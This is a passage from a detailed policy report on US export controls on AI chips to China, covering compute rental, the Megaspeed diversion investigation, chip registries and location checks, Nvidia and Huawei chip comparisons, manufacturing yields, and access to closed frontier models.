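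These percentages depend on China's total compute, which is also uncertain. In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated it at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. At the time, the newsletter put the rented share at more than a third. In November, ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* lowered that share to about a fifth. It used a new model, so the drop does not mean that Chinese companies were renting less. Rented chips tend to sit in larger clusters than domestic ones, and the rented share rises to a third, or about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, when counting only compute suitable for training the most advanced models.

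### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, did business that fits the rental route, and investigators are examining whether it also diverted chips. It was spun off from a Chinese gaming company in 2023 and became an official Nvidia cloud partner the same year, according to IBTimes Australia's *How Megaspeed Allegedly Moved Nvidia Chips Through Singapore and Malaysia*. Alice Huang, who served as its chief executive, became the controlling shareholder in March 2023. Its shares later passed to another Singaporean company, whose ultimate controller C4ADS could not identify, according to Financial Express' *Alice Huang barred from Singapore*.

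By November 2025 Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, worth $4.6 billion. Nvidia counted the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has publicly accounted for the other roughly 50,000, and Epoch AI's model is consistent with none of them having gone to China. Nearly $2 billion worth of Megaspeed's chips were in Malaysian and Indonesian data centres that appeared to serve Chinese customers remotely, which was legal at the time.

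Singapore's police and customs began investigating Megaspeed and several other companies in February 2025 over possible false declarations about servers. On 24 June, BIS officials checked Megaspeed's hardware. The police interviewed Ms Huang the same day and impounded her passport. She left Megaspeed in August, according to Financial Express' *Megaspeed breaks silence on Alice Huang, rejects reports about business*. When the American investigation became public in October, Nvidia denied that Megaspeed had any ties to China, Shilov reported in *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*.

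In February 2026 the police concluded that they had too little evidence to show that Ms Huang had committed the suspected offences. But they found that she had knowingly given inaccurate information to play down her role in the company, so the authorities gave her a stern warning and barred her from returning to Singapore. They were not investigating her for espionage. The investigation of Megaspeed and six other people remains open.

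Senator Maria Cantwell has demanded to know why the Commerce Department did not act on a classified warning about Megaspeed that she says it received in May 2026, according to UA.News' *US tightens controls on AI technology exports*. The warning's contents are not public. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that several agencies wanted to put Megaspeed on a list of suspected smugglers. The Commerce Department had not added Megaspeed to its trade blacklist by mid-November.

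Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who is not related to Ms Huang, resigned on 12 November after reports that he had had a relationship with her. American intelligence services reportedly concluded that she had passed information to Beijing, which denies it. BIS issued the rental rule four days later. Nvidia reinstated Mr Huang on 23 November. According to President Trump, the attorney general had assured him that nothing in the government's hands showed Mr Huang breaking the law (Orton, 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*). A committee of Nvidia's board is still investigating whether a foreign intelligence service targeted him (IndustryWeek, *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*).

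None of this proves that Megaspeed sent chips to China. The US government has confirmed a criminal investigation, and Malaysia is examining whether the company's local subsidiary re-exported any hardware. Malaysia's prime minister says there is no evidence that it did. Megaspeed says its business is lawful and has hired an American law firm to count its GPUs.

### Customer checks by cloud companies

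Checks on customers are the main way to enforce limits on chip rental, because an inspector can confirm that every chip is in its rack without learning who is using it. But a customer's name may reveal little. Korea JoongAng Daily reported that RiCloud AI, one of Nvidia's preferred partners and a subsidiary of a Shenzhen company, agreed to lease 300 servers with Nvidia's latest chips to a company that CBS News described as a small whisky importer in Taiwan. A cloud company would probably learn more by asking such a customer what it wants the servers for than by checking the company register.

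Nvidia began limiting Chinese rentals before the November rule came out. It told cloud partners that at least 51 per cent of their services had to go to non-Chinese firms, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, which cites the *Financial Times*. Nvidia gave the instruction verbally, for new contracts only, and has not confirmed it. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that foreign cloud providers complained it would hurt their business. But the quota is far looser than the November rule. A site with 100,000 H100s could still rent 49,000 of them to Chinese companies, more than sixty times the number that requires a licence under the rule.

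Some chip distributors have since gone further than the rule requires and reportedly refuse to supply anyone who rents any compute to Chinese businesses. A Chinese hospital that wants to rent twenty H100s for an ordinary medical model is far below the limit, but it may now struggle to find a cloud company that will serve it.

Chinese developers have already lost some capacity. Oracle cancelled a reported lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent in early November, and Moonshot gave up a $150 million data-centre deal in Indonesia. Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* cites a person familiar with Moonshot's operations, who said that losing all overseas compute could lengthen the time between the company's major releases from about six months to more than a year.

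ChinaTalk calculates that, by the end of 2028, Chinese developers will reach a given level of frontier compute a little over a month later for every tenth of China's rented compute that the rule stops. How much it stops depends partly on the exception for recommender systems. DayOne, which runs the two largest sites in the Malaysian state of Johor, gets 69 per cent of its revenue from one company with a short-video platform, probably ByteDance. That company could legitimately need a huge number of chips to rank videos. DayOne would have to know what runs on the chips, as well as who rents them, to be sure none were training a chatbot.

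The rule also leaves out data centres in the United States, because it controls exports and the chips there have not been exported. The Remote Access Security Act would cover this kind of rental, and cloud companies would have to check foreign customers more closely, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). The House of Representatives has passed it, but industry groups and foreign governments object to such broad powers over an international service (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). American investigators can easily reach American providers, so this gap should be easier to close than the one in Johor was.

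### Import reports, registries and investigators

Malaysia has required permits for the export and transit of advanced American AI chips since July 2025. Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore then fell by about 80 per cent, according to 80,000 Hours. This drop is the best evidence that any of these measures reduces diversion, though some of the trade may have moved to other countries.

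Export permits only reveal shipments that someone declares. If companies also had to report every advanced chip they import, Malaysian officials could compare imports with export permits and with the chips installed. A company that reported importing 10,000 chips, declared no exports and had 7,000 installed would have to explain the other 3,000. Those might be in a warehouse, so officials would still need to visit. Officials could also use the import reports to track how much compute Malaysia has and plan its electricity supply, even if the government does not care about American export rules.

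A chip registry would extend this across borders. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* proposes an international registry in which each chip has a unique identifier and sellers report every transfer. The identifier should be inside the chip, since in one case smugglers replaced the Nvidia labels with labels for an invented brand. With a registry, investigators could have checked which 50,000 chips were missing from Megaspeed's sites and who last reported owning them. But a dishonest owner can report a false location, and registering chips already sold would take years. Companies would also be reluctant to show competitors or foreign governments how much compute they own, so access to the records would need strict limits.

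Reports and registries are of little use if nobody follows up on discrepancies. BIS expects the rental rule to add about a hundred licence applications a year, and ChinaTalk says that BIS's processing times have already risen sharply. More staff could shorten the wait for honest buyers, inspect more sites and help foreign investigators. Singapore says that since September 2025 it has repeatedly asked the US Justice Department and the FBI to help secure Supermicro's cooperation, with limited results.

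A shortage of inspectors doesn't fully explain the Megaspeed case. BIS had inspected the company and other agencies wanted to list it, but the Commerce Department still didn't list it. More inspectors would have given the department more evidence, but its leaders would still have had to decide to act on it.

The reward for smuggling has also grown. A rack of Nvidia B300 chips that costs about $600,000 elsewhere reportedly sold for $2.8 million in China in October 2026, nearly five times as much. Epoch AI had previously found that chips resold for only one and a half to two times their original price. The higher price suggests that Chinese buyers are finding these chips harder to get, but it also leaves a smuggler $2.2 million per rack to cover costs and bribes and to compensate for the risk of prison.

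### Location checks built into chips

A location check tests where a chip is by measuring how long it takes to answer a message. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so:

Greatest possible distance = 200 km × (total delay − processing time) ÷ 2, with times in milliseconds

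Suppose a server in Singapore gets an answer from a chip after 2 milliseconds. The chip can be at most 200 kilometres away, even if it signed the number instantly, which is consistent with a data centre in Johor. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so an answer from there would take at least 26 milliseconds through fibre. Radio signals travel faster, at about 300 kilometres per millisecond, but would still need 17 milliseconds.

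The chip's owner can delay a reply but cannot make it arrive sooner than physics allows, so a fast reply proves that the chip is nearby. A reply that takes 40 milliseconds could come from Shenzhen, or from Johor over a congested network. Checkers therefore need servers close to the data centres, especially near China. Hanoi is roughly 150 kilometres from the Chinese border, so a server there could rule out China only for chips that replied within about 1.5 milliseconds.

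The proof also depends on the key staying secret. If someone copied it out of the chip, a computer near the server could respond in the chip's place. A chip that is switched off or disconnected doesn't respond at all. A missing response is a reason to send an inspector, but the chip might just be a spare in storage.

A location check cannot show who is using a chip. A server in Johor rented entirely to a company in Beijing would pass every time, so location checks help against diversion but cannot replace customer checks. They would have been most useful in a case like Megaspeed's, where the authorities needed to find tens of thousands of chips with only occasional inspections.

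The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would make location verification compulsory. The original bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require that advanced chips have it before export. Exporters would have to tell BIS if they learned a chip had been moved or tampered with, and the government would study whether to require further security features. Congress was still considering the bill in 2026. If it does not pass before the session ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

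Nvidia argues that backdoors and remote "kill switches" would give hackers a way in and destroy trust in American technology. Supporters of location checks reply that the checks need neither, since the chip only has to sign a number and outside experts could inspect the software. This answers the objection to location checks better than the objection to the bill, because nobody yet knows which further features the government would ask for. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia now requires cloud companies in Southeast Asia to use its Fleet Intelligence tracking to become official partners, which weakens its case. Its remaining objection is presumably to a government mandate, which would apply to every customer and which Nvidia could not change or withdraw.

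China's internet regulator cited American proposals for chip tracking when it summoned Nvidia over the H20 in 2025. It worries that a chip that reports its location to Americans might also let them monitor it or switch it off. Supporters of the checks can point out that most of the chips in question are barred from China anyway, but Beijing could use a compulsory location check as another reason to keep out chips that Washington is willing to license, such as the H200.

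## Can weaker chips make up for the ones a buyer is denied?

A Chinese developer that cannot import, rent or smuggle Nvidia's best accelerators can still use weaker ones. Huawei sells its Ascend chips in China, and Nvidia designed the H20 to stay within American export limits. Whether these are good enough depends on the job, because a chip that is poor for training a model can be good for running one.

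### What makes a chip good for AI

Export rules mostly measure arithmetic speed, but a chip also needs enough memory to hold the model, or its share of it, and enough memory bandwidth to fetch the weights quickly. Large jobs run on many chips at once. Software divides the work among them, and the links between them must carry intermediate results fast enough that no chip sits idle. Power use and reliability matter more as the number of chips grows.

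Arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth matter at different stages. When a model reads a prompt, a stage called prefill, it processes thousands of tokens together, so the chip fetches each weight once and uses it thousands of times. Arithmetic speed is then the limit, as it usually is in training. When the model writes its answer, a stage called decode, it produces one token at a time and has to fetch the weights again for each. The arithmetic units are then idle most of the time because memory bandwidth is the limit.

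### The H20 against the H100

The H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Nvidia's datasheet lists 80 gigabytes of memory with a bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second. The H20 performs only 296 trillion operations but has 96 gigabytes and 4 terabytes per second, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's latest regulation-compliant H20 GPU for China has been delayed*. To match 1,000 H100s, a buyer would need:

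Arithmetic: 1,000 × 1,979 ÷ 296 ≈ 6,700 H20s

Memory bandwidth: 1,000 × 3.35 ÷ 4.0 ≈ 840 H20s

Nvidia could also give the H20 fast links to other chips, because the 2023 rule no longer restricted link speed. Guru3D reported 900 gigabytes per second, the same as the H100, compared with 400 for the older A800.

How well the H20 runs models depends on how many people use it at once. Take a model with 70 billion parameters at 8 bits each, which fills 70 gigabytes, and suppose each conversation needs another gigabyte for its own text. Each token requires about two operations per parameter. If the chips ran at their full rated speed, the results would be:

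| Task | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| One conversation on one chip | 47 tokens per second | 56 tokens per second |
| As many conversations as fit on one chip | 420 tokens per second | 1,080 tokens per second |
| As many conversations as fit on eight chips | 23,900 tokens per second | 16,900 tokens per second |
| Reading a 10,000-token prompt on one chip | 0.7 seconds | 4.7 seconds |

A single H100 has room in memory for ten conversations and a single H20 has room for 26, so the H20 produces more than twice as much text. Eight chips of either kind have room for hundreds of conversations. The chips fetch the weights once for all the conversations but must do the arithmetic for each one, and the H20s do arithmetic too slowly to produce as much text as the H100s.

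Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023) calculated that one of Nvidia's chips for China would run language models over 20 per cent faster than the H100. They presumably meant the H20, whose memory bandwidth is 19 per cent higher. ChinaTalk calls it "arguably more powerful" than the H100 for serving users. That description is fair for long conversations, which use a lot of memory, but a busy chatbot answering short questions would probably run better on H100s.

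Training is much harder on H20s. DeepSeek's V3 run would take about five months on 750 H100s and almost three years on 750 H20s. A developer could match the H100s' speed by buying 6.7 times as many H20s, but the larger cluster would use more than three times as much power, even if each H20 drew only half of the H100's 700 watts.

The health authority that wanted 20 H100s for Kimi K3 could fit the model on 17 H20s and get slightly more total memory bandwidth. But the H20s would have about an eighth of the arithmetic speed, which matters because the authority's doctors want summaries of long patient files. One doctor would hardly notice the difference, but a few hundred asking at the same time would have to wait.

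### Huawei's chips and clusters

Huawei's main chip in 2026 is the Ascend 950, which has two versions. The 950PR is mainly for processing prompts and uses slower, more easily available memory. The 950DT is for generating answers and uses high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Most of the Huawei figures below come from Epoch AI. The arithmetic speed of the older 910C is calculated from ChinaTalk's conversion of that chip into H100-equivalents. That speed is for 16-bit arithmetic because the 910C supports 8-bit integers but not the 8-bit floating-point format used for the other speed figures.

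| Chip | 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | Memory (gigabytes) | Bandwidth (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 | 80 | 3.35 |
| Nvidia H20 | 296 | 96 | 4.0 |
| Nvidia B300 | About 4,500 | 288 | 8.0 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | About 760 at 16 bits | 128 | 3.2 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 1,000 | 128 | 1.6 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 1,000 | 144 | 4.0 |

Huawei's 950DT has about half the arithmetic speed of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Nvidia's B300 is 4.5 times as fast as the 950DT at 8 bits and 6.75 times as fast at 4 bits. But Epoch AI guesses that a 950DT costs about $20,000 and a B300 about $40,000. At those prices both chips offer the same memory bandwidth per dollar, so the gap in arithmetic speed overstates what a buyer who mainly wants to run models loses by choosing Huawei.

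Huawei tries to make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 of its 910C chips across 16 racks. On paper, the system equals about 295 H100s, while one Nvidia rack of 72 B300-class chips equals about 164. Huawei's Atlas 950 SuperPoD links up to 8,192 newer chips. At full size, it has about 114 times as many chips as the Nvidia rack but only about 17 times the 4-bit computing power.

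A system that large can't give every chip a fast path to every other. Huawei groups 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and eight pods in the system, and data travelling between distant chips passes through shared connections that may be congested. Nvidia's systems have a similar problem outside the rack, where the speed drops from 900 to 100 gigabytes per second per chip. Huawei's design suits models like Kimi K3, which use only a few of their many parts for each token, because engineers can spread those parts over many chips that exchange small messages. Huawei has not published measurements of how well this works across a full SuperPoD.

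Huawei's rotating chairman Xu acknowledged that a single Ascend chip could not match Nvidia's, according to IEEE ComSoc, which also notes how much power the large clusters use. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* lists spare grid capacity among China's advantages, so this power use matters less there than in places with crowded grids.

Software is a bigger problem. In tests that Epoch AI cites, changing the program that serves the model raised output on one type of Nvidia rack from 1,920 to 9,228 tokens per second per chip. Nvidia's programming system, CUDA, has benefited from years of complaints and corrections by the most demanding AI developers, while Huawei's equivalent, CANN, has had less such feedback. When DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek still could not complete a training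 run and went back to Nvidia.

TrendForce (2025) repeats a report that Huawei's 910C achieves 60 per cent of the H100's performance, although its rated arithmetic speed is about 77 per cent of the H100's. Weaker software could explain the difference, but the report is second-hand and the two figures may not measure the same work. Huawei has since published much of the code for CANN, its chip software, and designed the 950 to make it easier to adapt programs written for Nvidia chips.

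### Yield

Yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work. Dust and printing errors leave defects scattered over the wafer, and a large die is more likely to contain one than a small die. If defects fall at random and any defect ruins a die, then:

Yield = e^(−defects per square centimetre × die area in square centimetres)

Epoch AI illustrates this with a Huawei phone chip of 137 square millimetres and an assumed yield of 70 per cent, which implies about 0.26 defects per square centimetre. At the same defect rate, larger dies would do much worse:

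| Die | Area (square millimetres) | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| Phone chip | 137 | 70% |
| Ascend 950 (one of two) | 400 | 35% |
| Ascend 910C (one of two) | 665 | 18% |
| Near the largest a machine can print | 800 | 12% |

Real yields are usually better than this because designers include spare parts and switch off broken ones. The H100 uses 132 of the 144 processor cores on its die.

The formula helps explain why Huawei's 950 counts as only half an H100, when its predecessor, the 910C, counts as about three-quarters. Many of the 910C's dies reportedly came from TSMC. For the 950, Huawei depends much more on SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, and Epoch AI thinks Huawei chose smaller dies to get more working ones. On the table's figures, the smaller die doubles the usable silicon per wafer, but each finished chip contains 40 per cent less silicon.

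Low yield makes it harder to replace denied chips with a larger number of weaker ones, because the factory has to start more wafers for each working chip. Matching the arithmetic throughput of 1,000 H100s takes about 2,000 Ascend 950s, each with two dies, or 4,000 working dies in total. A wafer holds about 140 dies of this size, so SMIC would need about 80 wafers at a yield of 35 per cent and 140 at 20 per cent. With only 80 wafers at the lower yield, it could fill less than three-fifths of the order.

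SMIC does not publish its yields. Without EUV machines, it has to print fine patterns in several exposures, which creates more chances for error. Press reports in early 2025 put the yield for the 910C at about 40 per cent, up from 20 per cent a year earlier. An analyst's note from January 2026, reposted in the forum thread *Chinese semiconductor thread II*, says that SMIC must reach at least 50 per cent on its newest process for mass production of the 950 to succeed. An outsider can reasonably assume a yield between 20 and 50 per cent for 2026, but cannot narrow it much further.

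Estimates of SMIC's capacity are firmer. SemiAnalysis forecasts 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 for chips of the 7-nanometre class and finer, up from 45,000 at the end of 2025, and calls this forecast conservative. Huawei is also building its own factories, which The Decoder reports could match or exceed SMIC's capacity in 2026. If a third of SMIC's 60,000 monthly wafers went to the Ascend 950, SMIC could make about 3.4 million chips a year at a yield of 20 per cent and 8.6 million at 50 per cent. These totals are probably too high, because not every production line can run the newest process, and Tom's Hardware notes that phone processors and the rival designer Cambricon compete for similar wafers.

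Epoch AI expects Huawei to make only about 1.5 million Ascend chips of all kinds in 2026, mainly because of memory:

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Together these equal 880,000 H100s, less than 4 per cent of the 23 million that Epoch AI expects from Nvidia. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's estimates, the share is no more than 6 per cent. The foreign stockpile should run out during 2026. If Huawei had to rely entirely on Chinese HBM, its output might stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

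The Chinese figure is uncertain because production is growing quickly. Epoch AI reports that the memory maker CXMT used 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025, and that SemiAnalysis expects this to reach 30,000 by the end of 2026. The year's total depends heavily on whether CXMT gets there in August or December. It also depends on yield. If each layer in the earlier twelve-layer example survived assembly 95 per cent of the time instead of 99 per cent, 54 per cent of the stacks would work instead of 89 per cent.

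Prices confirm the shortage. Huawei raised the price of the 950DT by 60 per cent and blamed a lack of components, according to the Russian edition of the business magazine Inc. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of these chips in Inner Mongolia. That is half the supply Epoch AI estimates for the whole year, so other buyers could wait a long time.

### Faulty and distrusted chips

Even good accelerators fail often enough to disrupt a large cluster. While training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Faulty GPUs and their memory caused 220 of them, or one failure per chip every 11 years. A hospital with twenty chips could easily tolerate that rate, but a cluster of 1,000 equally reliable chips would have a failure every four days, and a cluster of 6,700 would have one roughly every 14 hours. A buyer who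 replaces a few strong chips with many weak ones therefore has to save the state of a training run more often and keep more spares.

A chip that keeps running but gives wrong answers, a fault known as silent data corruption, is harder to deal with than one that stops. Meta traced six of its interruptions to this fault. Operators can look for it by giving several chips the same calculation and comparing the results, but every test takes time away from useful work. Nvidia would not service clusters of smuggled chips, and ChinaTalk says it is still unclear how easily other engineers can repair them.

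A buyer may also refuse a chip that works. When China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20 in July 2025, it said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could be tracked and shut down remotely. It asked the company for an explanation and documents but published no technical evidence. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors, kill switches or spyware.

Neither side could easily prove its case to outsiders. Researchers could demonstrate a hidden function if they found one, but no practical test can rule one out in a chip with tens of billions of transistors. Keeping the servers off the internet reduces the danger by blocking commands from abroad, but it doesn't prevent a fault built in to appear on a certain date. Beijing also had a commercial reason to turn buyers away from Nvidia, since it wanted them to buy from Huawei. Techopedia's *China Bans Nvidia Chips*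 (2025) cites a *Financial Times* report that regulators had concluded domestic chips were comparable to the Nvidia models available in China.

### The case that the controls have slowed China

China has much less compute than the United States. According to Epoch AI, China had 15 per cent of the world's GPU cluster performance in May 2025, and the United States had about three-quarters. ChinaTalk's later estimate for China, 2.8 million H100-equivalents, is about an eighth of the world total, even counting smuggled chips and chips rented abroad.

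A low share does not by itself show that the controls caused the shortage, because American companies also spend far more on data centres. The prices Chinese buyers pay are better evidence. Some pay nearly five times the normal price for a smuggled rack, which shows that they want more chips than they have.

Chinese developers say the same. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. In its late 2025 report on V3.2, DeepSeek acknowledged that the model had less knowledge of the world than the leading closed models, and attributed this to less computation in training. That explanation is plausible, even though developers have a motive to blame outside forces for their weaknesses, because larger models trained on more text generally learn more facts.

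Controls may have done more to limit how many users a developer can serve. A few days after releasing Kimi K2 in July 2025, Moonshot acknowledged complaints that the model was extremely slow. Mint describes usage limits and dropped connections at Chinese AI companies that summer, and cites a report that DeepSeek had delayed a model to avoid similar problems. These problems came soon after Washington stopped sales of the H20, the permitted chip best suited to running models. American companies were also rationing access by spring 2026, so slow service alone is weak evidence that controls were the cause. The timing makes the H20 ban a likely cause of the Chinese companies' problems, though a popular launch would have strained any company's servers.

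The controls on manufacturing have probably had the clearest effect. SMIC cannot buy EUV machines, and Huawei has to split its product line because it lacks HBM. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030, assuming that China does not produce its own advanced lithography machines before then and that Huawei has no great success with its plan to stack one layer of processor circuits on another. Huawei now expects to launch its next generation, the Ascend 960, in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters early (City News Service, *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up*, 2026), but an earlier launch doesn't give it more memory to put in the chips.

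### The case that they have failed or backfired

If the controls were meant to stop China from training good models, they have failed. Mint reports that the Chinese model Kimi K2 beat some leading American models on tests of coding and science in 2025, and the US government took its successor, K3, seriously enough to discuss restricting Chinese models.

Scarcity may also have made Chinese engineers more efficient. DeepSeek's V4-Pro needs about 27 per cent of the arithmetic and 10 per cent of the working memory that V3.2 needed to handle a million tokens of text, according to figures in the newsletter DoDataThings. The memory saving is especially useful on chips short of HBM, because each server can hold more conversations. These gains let China do more with its compute, but they don't necessarily narrow the gap, because DeepSeek published its methods and American developers with far more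 chips can use them too. American developers also have good reason to cut costs, so some of these improvements would probably have appeared without the controls.

Opponents of the controls worry most about Huawei. Jensen Huang has argued that the restrictions help Nvidia's Chinese rivals by leaving them customers who would otherwise buy American chips. DeepSeek's order for 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips supports his argument. A large customer gives Huawei money for research, and the customer's engineers find faults in its CANN software for Huawei to fix. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million Nvidia H20s before April 2025. Continued H20 sales would have left Huawei with fewer sales of its own.

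But Beijing has protected Huawei's market as well, by telling companies not to buy chips that Washington was willing to license. China had also subsidised its chip industry for years before the October 2022 controls, and nobody can observe how quickly Huawei would have grown without the controls. Huawei cannot supply all its existing customers, so for now extra demand raises its prices and profits more than its output. The harm to Nvidia could become serious later, if Huawei gets enough memory and its software improves.

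### Which chips trained recent Chinese models?

Strong Chinese models would be good evidence against the controls if developers had trained them on weak chips. If developers used restricted American chips, then some of those chips got past the controls, but the models' success is little evidence of whether the chips matter.

In November 2026 the research group Unemployment Labs reported finding traces of Nvidia's Blackwell generation in the weights of six models that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had released since April, including Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. *How Nvidia’s export-banned Blackwell chips are showing up in Chinese AI models* (Mahadik, 2026) describes the study, which the former OpenAI researcher Will DePue led.

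The method relies on the random numbers that fill a model before training. An algorithm called Philox generates them from a starting number, or seed. Their order in the weights also depends on how many processor cores the chip has. According to Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models*, the H100 and H200 have 132, the B200 and B300 have 148, and the GB200 and GB300 have 152. Training leaves a few of the original numbers almost unchanged, so the researchers searched for combinations of seed and core count that would reproduce them.

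The weights of DeepSeek V4-Flash strongly match the output of a B300. Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* (2026), a Vietnamese article, reports that a B300 reproduced 461 of the 469 rows tested, 445 of them exactly, while an H100 could not. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. But the public code covers only five sets of weights and leaves out V4-Pro, and no outside group has fully repeated the tests on physical chips.

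The traces identify the chip that created the starting weights, but a developer could have created them on one cluster and trained the model on another. The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026) quotes the researchers as saying the evidence "supports, without proving" that the models were trained on Blackwell chips. This seems likely, since a developer has little reason to create the starting weights on a different cluster. The traces also do not reveal where the chips were. The White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios has accused Moonshot of obtaining GB300 servers and using others in Thailand, but renting such servers abroad was mostly legal at the time.

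Barik's *Did China use export-banned Nvidia chips* gives a research group's estimate that five training runs needed about 12,000 Blackwell chips in total (range 7,000 to 22,000), though the researchers told readers not to place much confidence in these numbers. That many Blackwells equal about 27,000 H100s, or around 1 per cent of China's estimated compute. If the estimate is roughly right, a country can be very short of chips overall and still train several strong models. But developers also need chips for experiments before the final training run and for serving users afterwards, so a shortage may slow research and service even while the best models still look impressive.

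Some Chinese developers appear not to need Blackwells. The latest models examined from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun carry traces of the older Hopper generation. The method cannot distinguish an H100 from an H800, which Chinese companies could buy legally until late 2023. The traces presumably don't come from the H20, which has far fewer working cores. Meituan says it trained its LongCat-2.0 model entirely on specialised AI chips. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* covered the 4,000 most-downloaded models in May 2026. Among the best-known developers, it recorded only Zhipu as disclosing training on Ascend chips, but many developers disclose nothing, so others may have used Ascends too.

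Weaker chips can thus train useful models, but the companies behind several of the strongest ones appear to have gone to considerable trouble to use Nvidia's best. This supports the view that the controls impose a real burden, but it also shows that they did not stop the companies from getting those chips.

A better test should come in 2027, when DeepSeek plans to train its V5 model mainly on Ascend 950s, according to Singh. The 160,000 chips it wants for Inner Mongolia would have the arithmetic capacity of about 80,000 H100s, roughly three times what the five Blackwell runs used together. If the chips arrive on time, that should be enough for a large training run. It is less clear whether Huawei's software and links can keep tens of thousands of chips working together for months, which they could not do for R2.

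## Who can use the most capable models, and can that access be withdrawn?

A buyer with enough chips still needs a model to run on them. The developers of the most capable models mostly keep the weights private and sell only access, so they can cut a customer off, and a government can order them to. In June 2026, a US government order led Anthropic to switch off two of its models for 18 days for both American and foreign customers.

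### Why frontier weights are hard to get

Copying a file of weights costs almost nothing, but training the model is expensive. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that the cost of hardware and energy for a frontier model's final training run has grown about 3.5-fold each year since 2020. If that continues, a single run will cost over a billion dollars by 2027. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs, the usual size for this work in 2026, costs $3–5 billion, and few researchers know how to use one well. The fifty top-ranked models all come from the United States or China.

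The cost of training a model to a given level of performance falls quickly. Better algorithms halve the compute needed about every eight months, which reduces it by a factor of about 23 over three years. At that rate, matching GPT-4, which cost OpenAI $78 million to train, would cost about $3.4 million three years later, before counting cheaper chips. A determined government can therefore train a model as good as the best of a few years ago, but the leading developers will have better models by then.

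Those developers also have reasons to keep their weights private. By selling only the use of a model, they can charge for every answer and don't have to trust buyers not to leak the weights. Some also think their models are too dangerous to hand out. More money would produce more frontier models, but would not get a customer the weights of an existing one. This is a case of denied access, because the owner could supply a copy for almost nothing but chooses not to.

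### Five ways to use a model

The table lists the ways of using a model by how much control the user has, from most to least.

| Way of using the model | Where the weights are | Who can end the access |
|---|---|---|
| Downloaded weights | On the user's own machines | Only someone who can take or disable the machines |
| Private installation | On the customer's machines, under a licence | The developer, by ending the licence |
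| Cloud deployment | With a cloud company such as Amazon | The cloud company, the developer or their governments |
| Paid interface | On machines the developer owns or rents | The developer or its government |
| Restricted partner programme | On machines the developer owns or rents | The developer or its government, which may also choose the partners |

A private installation suits a bank or ministry that wants to use a closed model without sending data off its premises. The developer has to trust the customer with the weights, so it is unlikely to offer its newest model this way.

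A customer with a cloud deployment can usually choose the country in which the cloud company processes its data, but it never receives the weights. The customer therefore has more control over its data than it would with a paid interface, but hardly any more control over whether the model stays available. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, companies that used Anthropic's models through the large cloud platforms lost access in June 2026 at the same time as everyone else, because the order applied to the developer.

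Customers who pay to use a model through the developer's own website or software interface must also accept the changes the developer makes to the service. For Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping customers' data for 30 days to study attempts to get round the model's safeguards (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026). Since July, when the safeguards block a request to Fable 5, an older model, Opus 4.8, has answered instead. Anthropic tells the user when this happens, but the user cannot turn off the substitution.

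Members of a restricted partner programme have the least control, though they often get the most capable version. In April 2026 Anthropic shared Claude Mythos Preview with a limited group of companies and institutions, and warned that the model was too good at finding security holes to distribute more widely (Fortune (2026)). Anthropic had reported that the model, on its own, found critical vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser. Partners in the programme, Project Glasswing, were to use it to find and fix such holes before attackers found them.

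Anthropic offered the next version as two products with the same underlying model. It sold Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to Glasswing partners. The government also began to help decide which customers could be trusted with a new model. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June to a short list of partners that the government had approved, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*.

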